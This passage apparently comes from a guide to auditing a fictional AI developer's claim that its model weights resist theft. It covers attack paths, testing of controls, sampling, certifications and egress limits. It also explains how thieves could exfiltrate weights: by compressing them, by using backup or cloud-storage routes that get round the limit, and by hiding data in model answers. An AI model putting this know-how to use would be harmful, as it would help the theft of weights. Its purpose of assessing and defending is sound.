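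The OC3 class includes both gangs and insiders, and RAND scored each attack for whichever member of the class is most capable of it. A gang may be best at finding a new software flaw and an employee best at extending existing access, so two high scores in the OC3 column do not show that one attacker could do both.

### How far to trust the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 from frontier AI companies, 6 government security specialists, 6 from the wider security industry, 4 independent AI experts and 2 specialists in insider threats. The experts first gave estimates. RAND then showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections over several rounds, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person.

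The scores are less precise than they look in a table. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments, so RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND also discarded opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack it had already carried out.

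The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary digital attacks. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which cover most of what a dishonest cloud technician might do. Most agreed that the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks was large. Fennmark's auditor can therefore rely more on the score for stolen passwords than on the score for vendors.

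RAND gives several reasons why the scores may be too low. Attackers may know methods that defenders don't, new methods appear, and the public hears about only some attacks. RAND also scored the vectors separately, so the table does not account for an attacker's skill at combining them.

The scores are also from 2024, before AI tools could do much of the work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people in offensive cyber operations and reached the conclusion in its title. It also called for tests against active defenders, because simpler tests had become too easy for the agents. To match the attacker profiles, the auditor could give OC1 and OC2 attackers the OC3 score for finding and using software flaws. There is less reason to raise their scores for bribery, which takes money and contacts.

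RAND's newer guidance, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), does not replace the table. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue, against 31 "high-feasibility" vectors, and estimates that companies will need six to twelve months to put them in place. The 2024 table has 29 vectors above the lowest score for OC3, so an auditor should not assume that the two lists match.

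### Joining vectors into attack paths

A vector is usually only one step in a theft. A stolen password, for example, may give access to an employee's email but not to the weights. An attack path is the whole sequence of steps, from what the attacker has at the start to a usable copy of the weights.

The auditor can trace paths backwards from each copy on the inventory. Suppose a compressed version sits on a research server. Twelve engineers can read it, and so can the backup program. The people who run the backup program can probably read it too, as can anyone who takes over one of their accounts. The auditor keeps asking who controls each account or machine until they reach one that an attacker already has or could plausibly get.

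Multiplying RAND's scores for each step would count some obstacles twice, because RAND's experts estimated the chance that the whole attack works, including any earlier attacks it depends on. The experts also generally assumed weaker defences than Fennmark claims to have. The scores can help the auditor decide which steps to consider, but the evidence for each barrier has to come from Fennmark.

The auditor can rank the paths by three things:

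- **Starting access.** An employee with a valid login begins several steps ahead of an outsider.
- **Independent barriers.** These are the obstacles that would still stand if the others failed.
- **Chance of detection.** An alarm counts only if somebody can respond before the copy is complete.

Longer attack paths give defenders more chances to detect an attack. If Fennmark has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each step, its chance of noticing at least one step of a five-step attack is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a one-step attack.

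The table shows one path for each of three attackers. The entries are what the auditor believes before testing anything.

| | Outsider | Employee | Cloud partner's technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | None | A login for research systems | A login for the partner's machines, and entry to the building |
| Copy within reach | A serving copy on Fennmark's cluster | A compressed research version | A serving copy at the partner |
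| Barriers | Staff login; gateway to the cluster; permission to read the weights; egress limit | Software that hinders copying; a second person's approval; egress limit | Encryption of stored files; the partner's egress limit |
| What the barriers share | The first three rely on one identity system | One administrator group runs the first two | The partner's administrators control both |
| Independent barriers | 2 | 2 | 1 |
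| Chance of detection | High, if somebody is on duty | Medium, because the work looks normal | Low, because Fennmark cannot see the partner's logs |
| Order of examination | Third | Second | First |

The auditor uses the ranking to decide where to look first, but it doesn't measure the odds of theft. Far more people can try the outsider's path than the technician's, so a small chance per attempt may add up over the year. The auditor needs to list a gang that has bribed the technician as a separate path.

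### The cloud partner as a technical route

Frontier developers share weights with cloud partners. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI named its partner Microsoft in a statement about control of its weights, around the time of RAND's interim report in 2023. Sharing weights this way adds a route to them that the developer's own defences may not cover.

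When Fennmark rents machines, it controls the software it installs on them, while the partner controls the building, the hardware and the underlying software. Fennmark can decide which of its own engineers may open the weights, but this may not restrict a technician who works on the underlying software or hardware. Encryption helps if the technician cannot get the key, but if the partner stores both the key and the files, the same people may control both.

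The auditor should ask the partner whether its backup system automatically copies Fennmark's disks and what happens to a disk that fails. The auditor should also ask which support staff can open a customer's machine to fix a fault, and whether Fennmark hears about it when they do. Each answer may add a copy to the inventory or a step to a path.

The partner also has suppliers, and in Fireworks AI's second breach the attackers got in through a supplier. Fennmark may have no contract with the partner's suppliers and may not know their names. The auditor should trace the supply chain to every company whose staff or systems could reach the weights, and record any point where the evidence stops.

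### Barriers that fail together

The outsider's path has four barriers, but the table lists only two as independent. The staff login, the gateway and the permission to read the weights all rely on one identity system, the software that confirms who somebody is and what they may do. An attacker who controls that system can pose as an authorised engineer at all three.

Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting past each of the three barriers. If the barriers were independent, the chance of getting past all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the attacker takes over the identity system, and with it all three barriers, the total rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8 per cent, which is about seven times as high.

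A fourth barrier that relied on the same identity system would lower this only to about 5.2 per cent. Halving the chance of losing the identity system would lower it to about 3.3 per cent. A company may therefore gain less from adding more login checks than from protecting the system behind them.

A single identity system lets Fennmark switch off a departing employee's access everywhere at once, and RAND includes single sign-on in its basic level, SL1. However, RAND's list for SL3 also includes two independent security layers, so the auditor has to find out whether Fennmark's second layer would still work if the first failed.

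To find shared dependencies, the auditor can ask the same questions about every barrier: which system checks the user's identity, who can change the settings, where the alarms go and who can delete the logs. Anything named in the answers for several barriers is a shared dependency. The auditor then assumes that an attacker controls it and counts the barriers left on each path. Some shared dependencies are easy to miss. If Fennmark's engineers use the same identity system to manage its cluster and its cloud partner, an attacker who takes over that system may reach the copies in both places, even though the two look separate.

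A group of administrators can also be a shared dependency. On the employee's path, the same group runs the software that hinders copying and the system for a second person's approval. If one member can change the software and approve their own request, neither barrier stops that person. Fennmark's claim covers any one person at the company, whatever their access, so it would then depend on the egress limit and on whether the same administrator can change that too. Fennmark could divide these powers between two groups. A theft would then need two dishonest people, a case the claim explicitly excludes.

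## Testing the security controls

Every barrier on an attack path depends on controls, specific safeguards that an auditor can check. On the employee's path, for example, Fennmark relies on a second person's approval to stop an engineer from reading the weights alone. The auditor must test whether these controls work, starting with those on the highest-ranked paths.

### RAND's control set for SL3

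RAND's August 2026 framework contains 262 controls against 31 attack vectors. It suits Fennmark's claim well because it is meant to stop organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND designed it so that companies could introduce the controls step by step.

The controls come from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which RAND adapted to model weights. The catalogue sorts controls into families, such as access control and personnel security, and gives each control a code. AC-3(2), for example, is dual authorisation, or approval by two people. Its text, reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, requires dual authorisation for certain actions but leaves a blank for the organisation to list them. One company might list any action that reads the weights and another only deleting them, and both could say they had adopted AC-3(2). Many controls in the catalogue have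 similar blanks, so the auditor should read what Fennmark wrote in them before testing anything.

The SL3 benchmark from RAND (2024) is shorter and more loosely worded. Together with the two lower levels, it lists a little over a hundred measures, but the totals are hard to compare because one of those measures is to implement NIST SP 800-171, which itself contains about a hundred requirements. The wording matters more to an auditor than the length. The benchmark includes "frequent compromise assessment", for instance, and two auditors could easily disagree about what that means. Catalogue controls have standard wording and an official explanation, so auditors are more likely to test the same thing.

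RAND acknowledged a drawback of standard wording in 2024. A very prescriptive framework can lead a company to focus on a fixed list instead of its own needs. Fennmark might spend months on the last few controls in the set while nobody looks at the technician at its cloud partner.

Most controls that protect weights, such as prompt software updates, staff training and checks on suppliers, would suit any company with valuable secrets. The 2024 benchmark puts measures specific to weights in a separate category. At SL3 these include keeping the weights on a few central systems, using dedicated machines, and letting staff work with the weights only through software that hinders copying.

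The auditor also needs to know which attack each control is supposed to stop. The table gives illustrative pairings for Fennmark, using attacks and measures from RAND's 2024 report.

| Attack | General control | Control specific to weights |
|---|---|---|
| A gang steals an engineer's password | A physical security key at login | A second person's approval before anyone reads the weights |
| A gang exploits a known software flaw | A deadline for installing updates | As little code as possible on the machines that read the weights |
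| A rival bribes an employee | A programme to spot insider threats | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying |
| A thief finds a poorly protected copy | A record of all devices on the network | A few monitored storage systems for all copies |

A published mapping of controls to threats can save time, but the auditor should check that each link makes sense. A separate RAND guide to AI security lists the threats that each of its controls reduces. For encrypting weights and restricting access to them, it lists model theft, supply chain attacks and model extraction. The link to extraction is weak, because that attack needs only the model's answers. MITRE, an American research non-profit, has a framework called SAFE-AI for choosing and assessing NIST controls against AI-specific threats. Some of those threats, such as poisoned training data, have little to do with theft.

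Mapping also shows why an overall score can mislead. If Fennmark passes 255 of the 262 controls, it can advertise a score of 97 per cent. But if the seven failures include both controls between the technician and the weights, nothing stops the technician from reaching the weights. RAND similarly warned in 2024 that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

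The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts the same catalogue to defend against the most capable state attackers, but so far covers only measures that take years to prepare. It adds requirements such as a network with no outside connections, specially built facilities, and AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer.

### Three questions about each control

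For each control, the auditor asks whether it is well designed, is in place and worked throughout the period. Suppose Fennmark requires an escort for every visitor to its data centre. The design is poor if the rule exempts the contractors who repair the cooling system, since they could copy a disk as easily as anyone else. The rule is in place if a guard refuses to let the auditor walk in alone. To find out whether it worked throughout the period, the auditor has to check visits on many other days.

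The auditor can examine records, interview people or test a control directly, and each method has a weakness. A visitor log might name an escort who never left the front desk. A guard might describe the official rule when asked what usually happens. A direct test shows only how the control worked that day, and it may have worked because everyone knew the auditor was coming.

These weaknesses matter less when the auditor compares the results. If the guard says that every visitor has an escort, but the log shows a repair team entering at 2 a.m. when no escort was on shift, at least one of the two accounts is wrong. The auditor can then ask the repair company how its staff got in.

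Controls that people carry out need more evidence than controls that software enforces. A guard told to admit people only in pairs may sometimes forget, so the auditor has to check many visits. An electronic door that opens only for two badges will normally behave the same way each time, so the auditor can test it once and then check whether anyone changed its settings during the year. For SL3, RAND's 2024 benchmark recommends enforcing security policies through code where possible, which makes them easier to audit and harder to ignore.

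Fennmark's claim covers the whole of 2028, but the auditor does the fieldwork in March. Most of the records therefore come from the previous twelve months. They support the claim for the rest of 2028 only if Fennmark keeps the same controls and staffing. A control that Fennmark introduced in January has only two months of records, however good its design. Since RAND expects companies to introduce its controls gradually, the auditor should ask when each one started.

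### Approval by two people for access to weights

Fennmark's claim covers theft by any one person at the company or its cloud partner, so it relies heavily on this control. The auditor starts with the written rule and looks for ways one person could satisfy it alone. An engineer might be able to approve their own request, or hold two accounts and use one to approve requests from the other. An approval might also last a year, which would let the engineer read the weights alone for most of that time.

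If ordinary software enforces an approval step, an administrator may be able to switch it off. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which two people each hold part of a cryptographic secret and neither can unlock the weights alone. The auditor should still ask about backups of the secret, because one person may hold both parts.

To check whether the approval step is in place, the auditor can ask an engineer to request a dummy file protected the same way as the weights. The engineer first tries to approve the request alone, then asks a colleague without approval authority to approve it. Both attempts should fail. An administrator should also show what happens if they try to turn the approval step off.

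To find out whether the control worked throughout the period, the auditor should start with the log of every time someone read the weights and look for a matching approval that was valid at that moment. Starting with Fennmark's approvals and checking that each has two names would miss the worst failures, because an engineer who gets round the approval system leaves no approval to check.

Emergency accounts are a common weakness. NIST advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public safety may require an immediate response. Fennmark has the more ordinary worry that the model may go offline at 3 a.m. when only one engineer is awake, so it creates an account that one person can use alone. In the records, the auditor finds several reads of the weights with no matching approval. All of them came from this account, some on nights when the model was working normally.

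An engineer may have used the emergency account for an innocent reason, such as convenience. But the account still lets one person reach the weights alone. If Fennmark reviews its use only the next morning, a thief may already have copied the weights. Fennmark could instead set the account to page a second engineer, who must approve the access before the files open.

An approver may also grant requests without reading them, which is harder to detect because every record still has two names. Suppose the approver usually responds within four seconds, which is too short to read the request. The auditor can choose a few recent approvals and ask the approver what each one was for. If the approver doesn't know, a dishonest engineer could get access just by asking. Fennmark's claim excludes two insiders working together, but it still covers this case because the approver was careless and only the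 engineer was dishonest.

NIST suggests rotating the people who approve requests to reduce the risk of collusion. The auditor can count how often each pair of people approved each other's requests. If one pair accounts for most of these approvals, the auditor has good reason to check whether they read the requests before approving them, though they may just work the same shift.

### Removing unused access rights

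A gang could steal any login that can reach the weights. The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report disagreed sharply about how many people should have such access. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. An auditor can object to access that nobody uses without settling this disagreement.

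Suppose 60 people have permission to read Fennmark's weights, but only 22 did so in the past six months. The other 38 permissions add risk and may bring no benefit. Some will be justified, for example because an engineer has to be ready for an emergency. The auditor should ask for the reason behind each unused permission and check whether the person's manager gives the same reason.

The evidence comes from three dated lists showing who has permission, when each person last used it, and who has left or changed jobs. The human resources department usually keeps the list of job changes, so that list is a useful check on the administrators who manage access. It won't include the cloud partner's staff or most contractors, so Fennmark has to get their names from their employers. If the partner tells Fennmark about departures only once a year, a former technician's login could work for months.

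If Fennmark relied only on the European code's six-monthly access checks and staff left at random times, a former employee's access would last three months on average and six at worst. A better design is to cancel access on the day someone leaves and use the regular check to catch mistakes. The auditor can calculate how long each person kept access after leaving, for every departure in the past year and not just a sample.

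A regular check can also fail even when its paperwork is perfect, for example if each manager gets a list of names, clicks "approve all" and signs on time. The auditor can spot this from how long each check took and what it changed. If a manager reviewed 60 people in one minute and removed nobody, although two of them had already moved to the sales department, the check did not work. With the security team's agreement, the auditor could also add a fictional employee with no real access before the next check and see whether the manager notices.

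Programs have access rights too, but human resources doesn't report when a program is retired. An engineer may also create a digital key for a backup program and then leave the company. Fennmark disables her account the same day, but the key belongs to the program, so it still works, and she can use it if she kept a copy. The auditor should look for keys whose creator has left, and ask the security team to confirm that disabling a test account also disables the keys created with it. Fennmark should give each program's access a named owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

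### Hardened staff devices

Hardening a device means removing or blocking things an attacker could use, such as outdated software and unnecessary programs. RAND's 2024 report gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. Attackers got in through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. Even if LastPass had protected its own servers well, it could still have been exposed this way.

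An auditor can compare Fennmark's rules with the update deadlines in RAND's 2024 benchmark. For SL2, the suggested deadlines for installing security updates are 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems, and any device that misses its deadline should lose access. The suggested deadlines for SL3 are shorter. These deadlines may now be too long for the laptops of people who can access the weights. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, and AI tools like those Hacktron used against OpenAI's forum have shortened the time attackers need to exploit it.

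A stricter design lets a device run only programs on an approved list. This works best on machines that do one job, such as those that store the weights. It is much harder on a researcher's laptop, because researchers write and run new programs all day. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues address this by banning interactive programming on systems with direct access to the weights and running experiments on separate, confined machines. Fennmark could separate the work this way without an SL5 building.

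Companies usually track their devices with management software, but its summary screen can be misleading. Suppose Fennmark's screen shows 400 laptops, all up to date. The auditor compares this with a year of login records and finds that staff used 412 different devices. The other 12 are two new laptops that nobody had registered and ten home computers. The software could not report problems on them because they were not in its inventory.

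The auditor can bring an unregistered laptop and ask an engineer to log in from it with a valid password and security key. If the login works, a thief who tricks an engineer may also be able to log in from an unregistered computer. If it fails, Fennmark still has to explain how the ten home computers connected. Perhaps Fennmark started blocking unregistered computers last month, in which case the control is in place now but was not for the whole audit period.

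The summary screen also shows only the present state, and Fennmark may have updated every laptop in the week before the auditor arrived. The auditor should ask when each important update was released and when each device installed it. If a laptop took 40 days to install an update in November, the auditor should check whether it lost access after the seventh day. If it could still connect, the deadline was not enforced. The auditor should also look for exemptions, which senior staff may obtain because they dislike interruptions.

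### Logs and alerts

A log can help Fennmark stop a theft while it is happening or find out afterwards what the thief took. Under RAND's 2024 benchmark, SL1 requires a record of which account reached the weights and when. SL2 adds a log of every sensitive action, kept in a system that accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit old ones. At SL3, software also looks for unusual behaviour and people review sensitive actions. The benchmark does not require hardware to protect the logs until SL4, so a company at SL3 may still have an administrator who could tamper with them. The auditor should identify any such administrator and find out whether a copy of the log exists somewhere that person cannot reach.

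An auditor can test an alarm with a single harmless event. The auditor creates a decoy file that Fennmark's software treats as weights and has an engineer start copying it at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Only one contact in the security team knows about the test. Suppose the log records the copying after one minute and the software raises an alert after four. An analyst opens the alert 95 minutes after the copying began and takes another 50 to reach someone authorized to cut the connection, for a total of 145 minutes. At one gigabit per second, copying a terabyte takes about 133 minutes, so a real thief would have finished 12 minutes earlier.

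In this example, Fennmark's engineers could truthfully say that the log and the alert worked, but the response was weak. Fennmark could easily fix this by letting the analyst on duty cut the connection without asking anyone.

Many alarms fail because they go off too often. Suppose Fennmark's software checks 10,000 actions a day and flags 1 per cent of them. If each of the 100 alerts takes ten minutes to investigate, the team needs nearly 17 hours a day to keep up. Staff may close alerts without reading them, which the auditor can see when somebody closes 40 in the same minute. They may also raise the threshold until the software flags almost nothing. The settings history should show who changed the threshold, when, and whether anyone considered which attacks the new one would miss.

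Missing logs can be just as bad. Suppose the cloud partner updates its software and its logs stop reaching Fennmark. The security team sees no alerts from the partner and assumes nothing is wrong. To find such gaps, the auditor can plot the number of daily log entries from each source over the year. If the partner normally sends thousands a day but sent none from 3 to 19 October, nobody was watching those copies for 17 days. The partner may still have the original entries. If it doesn't, the auditor has to report that there is no evidence either way for that period.

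An insider threat programme is much harder to test than an alarm. NIST's catalogue calls for one that combines technical logs with information from other departments, including human resources, because some insider crimes follow visible signs such as disgruntled behaviour or conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using personnel records raises serious privacy concerns, so lawyers should take part. An auditor can confirm that Fennmark has a team, that it meets and that human resources passes information on. But if the team opened no cases last year, it may have missed the warning signs, or there may have been none. The auditor could give the team a written description of a fictional engineer and ask what it would do, though a good answer is weaker evidence than a real case handled well.

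### Sampling and its limits

Fennmark's staff may make far more requests than an auditor can read. Suppose each research job that loads the weights needs an approval, and the company recorded 6,000 approvals in the past year. The auditor could check a random sample of 59 in detail. If none has a defect, the auditor can infer something about the other 5,941.

Suppose 5 per cent of the approvals are defective. Each randomly chosen record then has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, and the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. If more than 5 per cent are defective, a clean sample is even less likely. Auditors choose 59 because it is the smallest sample size that brings the chance below 5 per cent; with 58 records it is about 5.1 per cent.

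The result doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that Fennmark's approvals are fine. It means that an auditor who used this test on companies with a defect rate of 5 per cent would wrongly pass about one in twenty of them. The test is much weaker against lower rates:

| Defective approvals among 6,000 | Share of the total | Chance that 59 random records show no defect |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 0.2% |
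| 300 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 120 | 2% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 99% |

If 60 approvals are defective, the auditor is more likely than not to draw a sample with no defects. Checking 299 records would reduce the chance of missing a 1 per cent defect rate to below 5 per cent, but would take about five times as much work.

The auditor has to define what counts as a defect before drawing the sample. For example, an approver who wrote the wrong project code made a clerical mistake, but an engineer who approved their own request defeated the control. If the auditor decides which mistakes count after seeing them, Fennmark will have an incentive to argue that each one is minor. The auditor should also decide in advance what to do about a single defect. An auditor who allows for one defect needs a sample of 93 records to draw the same conclusion about a 5 per cent rate.

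The calculation fails if Fennmark picks the records. Even if half of the 6,000 approvals were defective, the company could find 59 good ones to hand over. Even a well-meaning employee might choose records that are complete and easy to explain, which are the least likely to contain a defect. The auditor should therefore get the full list, select records from it at random and watch as an engineer retrieves each one.

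The list the auditor samples from must also be complete. Reads of the weights through the emergency account are not among the 6,000 approvals, so sampling the approvals cannot find them. Defects may also cluster in one place. If the cloud partner handles only 100 of the approvals, a random sample of 59 will include about one of them on average. The auditor should sample the partner's approvals separately, since its technician has the shortest path to the weights.

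The most serious limitation of sampling is that a thief may need only one exception. Sampling suits questions about how often something goes wrong, such as whether staff usually fill in a form correctly, but Fennmark's claim is about whether anyone can obtain a copy. If one of the 6,000 approvals let an engineer acting alone read the weights, a sample of 59 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

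For failures like that, the auditor should check every record by computer. A short program can compare the full access log with all 6,000 approvals and list every reading that lacked approval by two different people. A person then examines only the exceptions. The program can't judge whether an approver read the request or whether the stated reason was true, so a random sample is still useful for checking those. The auditor can also add records that look risky, such as approvals at night or for people about to leave, as long as these records stay out of the calculation for the random sample.

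### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Fennmark and its cloud partner may already have SOC 2 or ISO 27001 reports, two of the most common kinds, from other assessors. Both can save the auditor work if they cover the right systems and dates.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year, which makes it much more useful for Fennmark's claim. It describes the assessor's tests and lists any exceptions, so the auditor should read those pages as well as the overall opinion.

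ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company has a system for identifying risks, choosing controls, checking them and correcting problems. It must also document which controls from the standard's reference list it uses and why it left out any others. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. It shows that an accredited body found the management system to meet the standard, but it provides very little information about how any single control performed.

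In both cases, the company largely decides which systems to include. The partner's SOC 2 report might cover its ordinary storage service but leave out the AI processors that Fennmark rents. It may also exclude the partner's suppliers, even though attackers reached Fireworks AI's research machines through a supplier. SOC 2 reports often list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing former employees' access. If Fennmark never read that list, each company may think the other is operating those controls.

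The partner's report can also leave a gap in time. If it ends on 31 December 2027, it does not cover January to March 2028. Companies often fill the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed. The letter is only the partner's own claim, so the auditor should ask for the change records for those months.

Neither document sets a goal like Fennmark's, such as protection from RAND's class OC3 or a maximum chance of theft, and neither specifically requires an inventory of model weights. A clean SOC 2 report could include good evidence that the partner removes former employees' access on time, but it would not normally show whether a current technician can copy a terabyte of weights without setting off an alarm.

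The evidence on whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches is indirect. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that American compliance regimes had more frequent security gaps where one of their four foundations, such as verification or enforcement, was weak. This suggests that the quality of a certification scheme matters, but the finding concerns whether companies adopt security measures, not how often attackers get in.

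Breach counts alone would not show whether certification helps either. Suppose 10 of 100 certified companies reported a breach last year, compared with 5 of 100 uncertified ones. Certification might be useless, but the certified companies might also be larger, attract more attackers and notice more of the break-ins. If the numbers were reversed, certification might have helped, or careful companies might be more likely to seek it. A fair comparison would need companies similar in size, data and ability to detect attacks.

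Mitch and colleagues also considered a voluntary certification scheme run by the AI industry, with an outside audit, continuous monitoring and a public list of certified companies. They rated the security it would achieve as medium-low, partly because the organisers might weaken the requirements to attract more members. But they thought the industry's technical knowledge could make the requirements more practical.

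Fennmark's auditor should therefore not lower the estimated chance of theft just because Fennmark's partner has a certificate. The individual test results are more useful. If the SOC 2 assessor tested visitor records at the right building throughout 2027 and found no exceptions, the auditor can spend less time on visitors and more on what the technician can do after reaching the machines.

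## Checking the technical limits on copying weights

A technician who can open Fennmark's weights still has to get them out of the building, over a network or on a disk. Because the model fills a terabyte, the company can slow a thief down by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. This cap, called an egress limit, still helps after an attacker has got past the login and the approval step.

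### How long a copy takes

Network speeds are in bits per second, and there are eight bits in a byte, so one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time to copy the whole model:

| Speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

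The right limit depends on how long Fennmark needs to notice a transfer and stop it. In the alarm test described earlier, 145 minutes passed before anyone could cut the connection. Copying the weights would take longer than that at any speed below about 920 megabits per second (8 trillion bits divided by 8,700 seconds). The alarm in that test went off within minutes, but a thief who sends data slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic may trigger no alarm, and Fennmark might find the intrusion only weeks later. If discovery takes 30 days, the limit has to be about 3 megabits per second.

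The limit also has to apply to the machines' combined traffic. If Fennmark allows each of 40 servers 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls all of them can send 400 megabits per second and copy the model in under six hours.

Customers' answers leave through the same connection, so the limit can't be lower than normal traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. With a million daily users, Fennmark would send out 30 gigabytes a day, or 2.8 megabits per second on average. A limit of 10 megabits per second would leave room for busy hours. If each user also received one picture a day, the average would rise to about 142 megabits per second, which would rule out a low limit on those servers. Research machines serve no customers, so Fennmark can give them a much lower limit.

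### Smaller copies

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first, with some loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* measured that loss on two small models that originally used 16 bits per parameter. The scores are percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25. The last column applies the same number of bits per parameter to Fennmark's 500-billion-parameter model.

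| Model tested | Bits per parameter | Size reduction | MMLU score | Fennmark's model at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | 9.3 days |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 28 hours |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 16 hours |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 8 hours |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | 9.3 days |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 42 hours |
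| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 31 hours |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 | 21 hours |

The study describes the result at 1.15 bits as sixteenfold compression, although the figures work out to about fourteenfold. The larger model lost more quality, perhaps because the researchers used only a twentieth as much text to restore its quality. They suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might be compressed 160-fold, but for that model they checked only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test its answers.

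These results don't show how well a frontier model would survive compression. A model that loses little on MMLU could also lose more on harder work, such as long programming tasks. But Fennmark's claim covers any usable copy, so its auditor should be cautious and assume that fourteenfold compression works and that a thief would need to move only 72 gigabytes.

For a copy of that size, the limit that matches a 145-minute response falls from 920 to about 66 megabits per second. If Fennmark needs 30 days to notice, the limit falls to about 0.2 megabits per second, which is less than a tenth of the average customer traffic. On the machines that answer customers, an egress limit therefore can't protect Fennmark from a thief who stays unnoticed for a month.

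The study worked through a similar case, in which a thief steals a model of 1.8 trillion parameters by hiding data in answers to 200,000 customer accounts. Its assumptions imply that theft through text alone would take about 16 years without compression and about six months with 32-fold compression. If the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. If every user also receives a picture, the time falls from about four months to four days. These figures show how much the result depends on size, but they are not a forecast, because the daily chance of detection is a guess and 32-fold compression is stronger than anything in the table above.

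### What Anthropic has published about its limits

In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed. It also said it might eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks. Work on the limits had already been useful in another way, because the company first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

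According to the same report, Anthropic was still reducing exceptions to its controls in general. Exceptions to an egress limit matter a great deal because a thief needs only one unrestricted connection.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the limits make theft of its "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. A separate control stops staff and programs from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic's claim excludes insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Fennmark's claim includes those people, so copying all of Anthropic's controls might not be enough to support it.

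Egress limits were still among the ten controls Anthropic listed in its August 2026 risk report, according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers don't know whether egress limits are among them.

Neither the May 2025 nor the February 2026 description gives the speed limit. There is good reason for secrecy, since a thief who knew the limit could stay just below it. But an outsider can't calculate whether a thief could copy enough to be useful before anyone responded without knowing the limit, the size of the smallest useful copy and the response time. Fennmark's auditor should get all three figures and put them in the confidential annex.

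### Testing Fennmark's limit

The auditor first finds out where Fennmark enforces the limit. If software on the server that holds the weights enforces it, an attacker who controls that server can switch it off. Separate network equipment is safer if different people run it. RAND's list includes hardware that caps the rate at SL4 but not at SL3, so Fennmark could meet the SL3 benchmark without such hardware. The cloud partner's own administrators, including the technician the limit is meant to stop, may control the equipment there.

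Next, the auditor asks who can change the limit. The settings history should show every change during the year, who made it and who approved it. Suppose Fennmark raised the limit to 1 gigabit per second in August to move data between sites and lowered it nine days later. A thief could have taken the whole model in the first three hours. Fennmark could avoid this by making temporary changes expire automatically after the planned transfer.

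Some routes may avoid the limit altogether:

| Route | How it might avoid the limit | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | They use a private link to another site | Whether that link has its own limit, and who can read the backups |
| Cloud storage | Data moves inside the provider's network and never crosses Fennmark's boundary | Whether the servers can write to an account Fennmark doesn't own |
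| Remote administration | Engineers' connections are exempt so that they can fix faults | Whether the connection allows file transfers |
| Crash reports | They may contain whatever was in the computer's memory | Where the reports go and how large they can be |
| Disks | Nobody needs a network to carry one out | Searches at the exit, and records of failed disks |

Finally, the auditor tests the limit with a harmless 72-gigabyte file, the size of the smallest copy the auditor considers usable. Random data works well because it contains nothing secret and can't be compressed in transit. The auditor asks an engineer to send the file three times to a machine Fennmark controls: once as fast as possible, once just below the limit, and once in pieces from many servers at the same time.

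Suppose the equipment holds the first transfer to 10 megabits per second and raises an alert within a minute. The second transfer finishes after 16 hours without raising an alert. The limit worked as Fennmark set it, but a thief who knew the setting could have stolen a compressed copy of the weights. Fennmark could lower the limit or cap the total each server may send in a week.

### Checking that answers are genuine

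An attacker who controls the servers that answer customers could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. An egress limit can't block those answers without cutting off customers, but Fennmark can check whether its model produced them.

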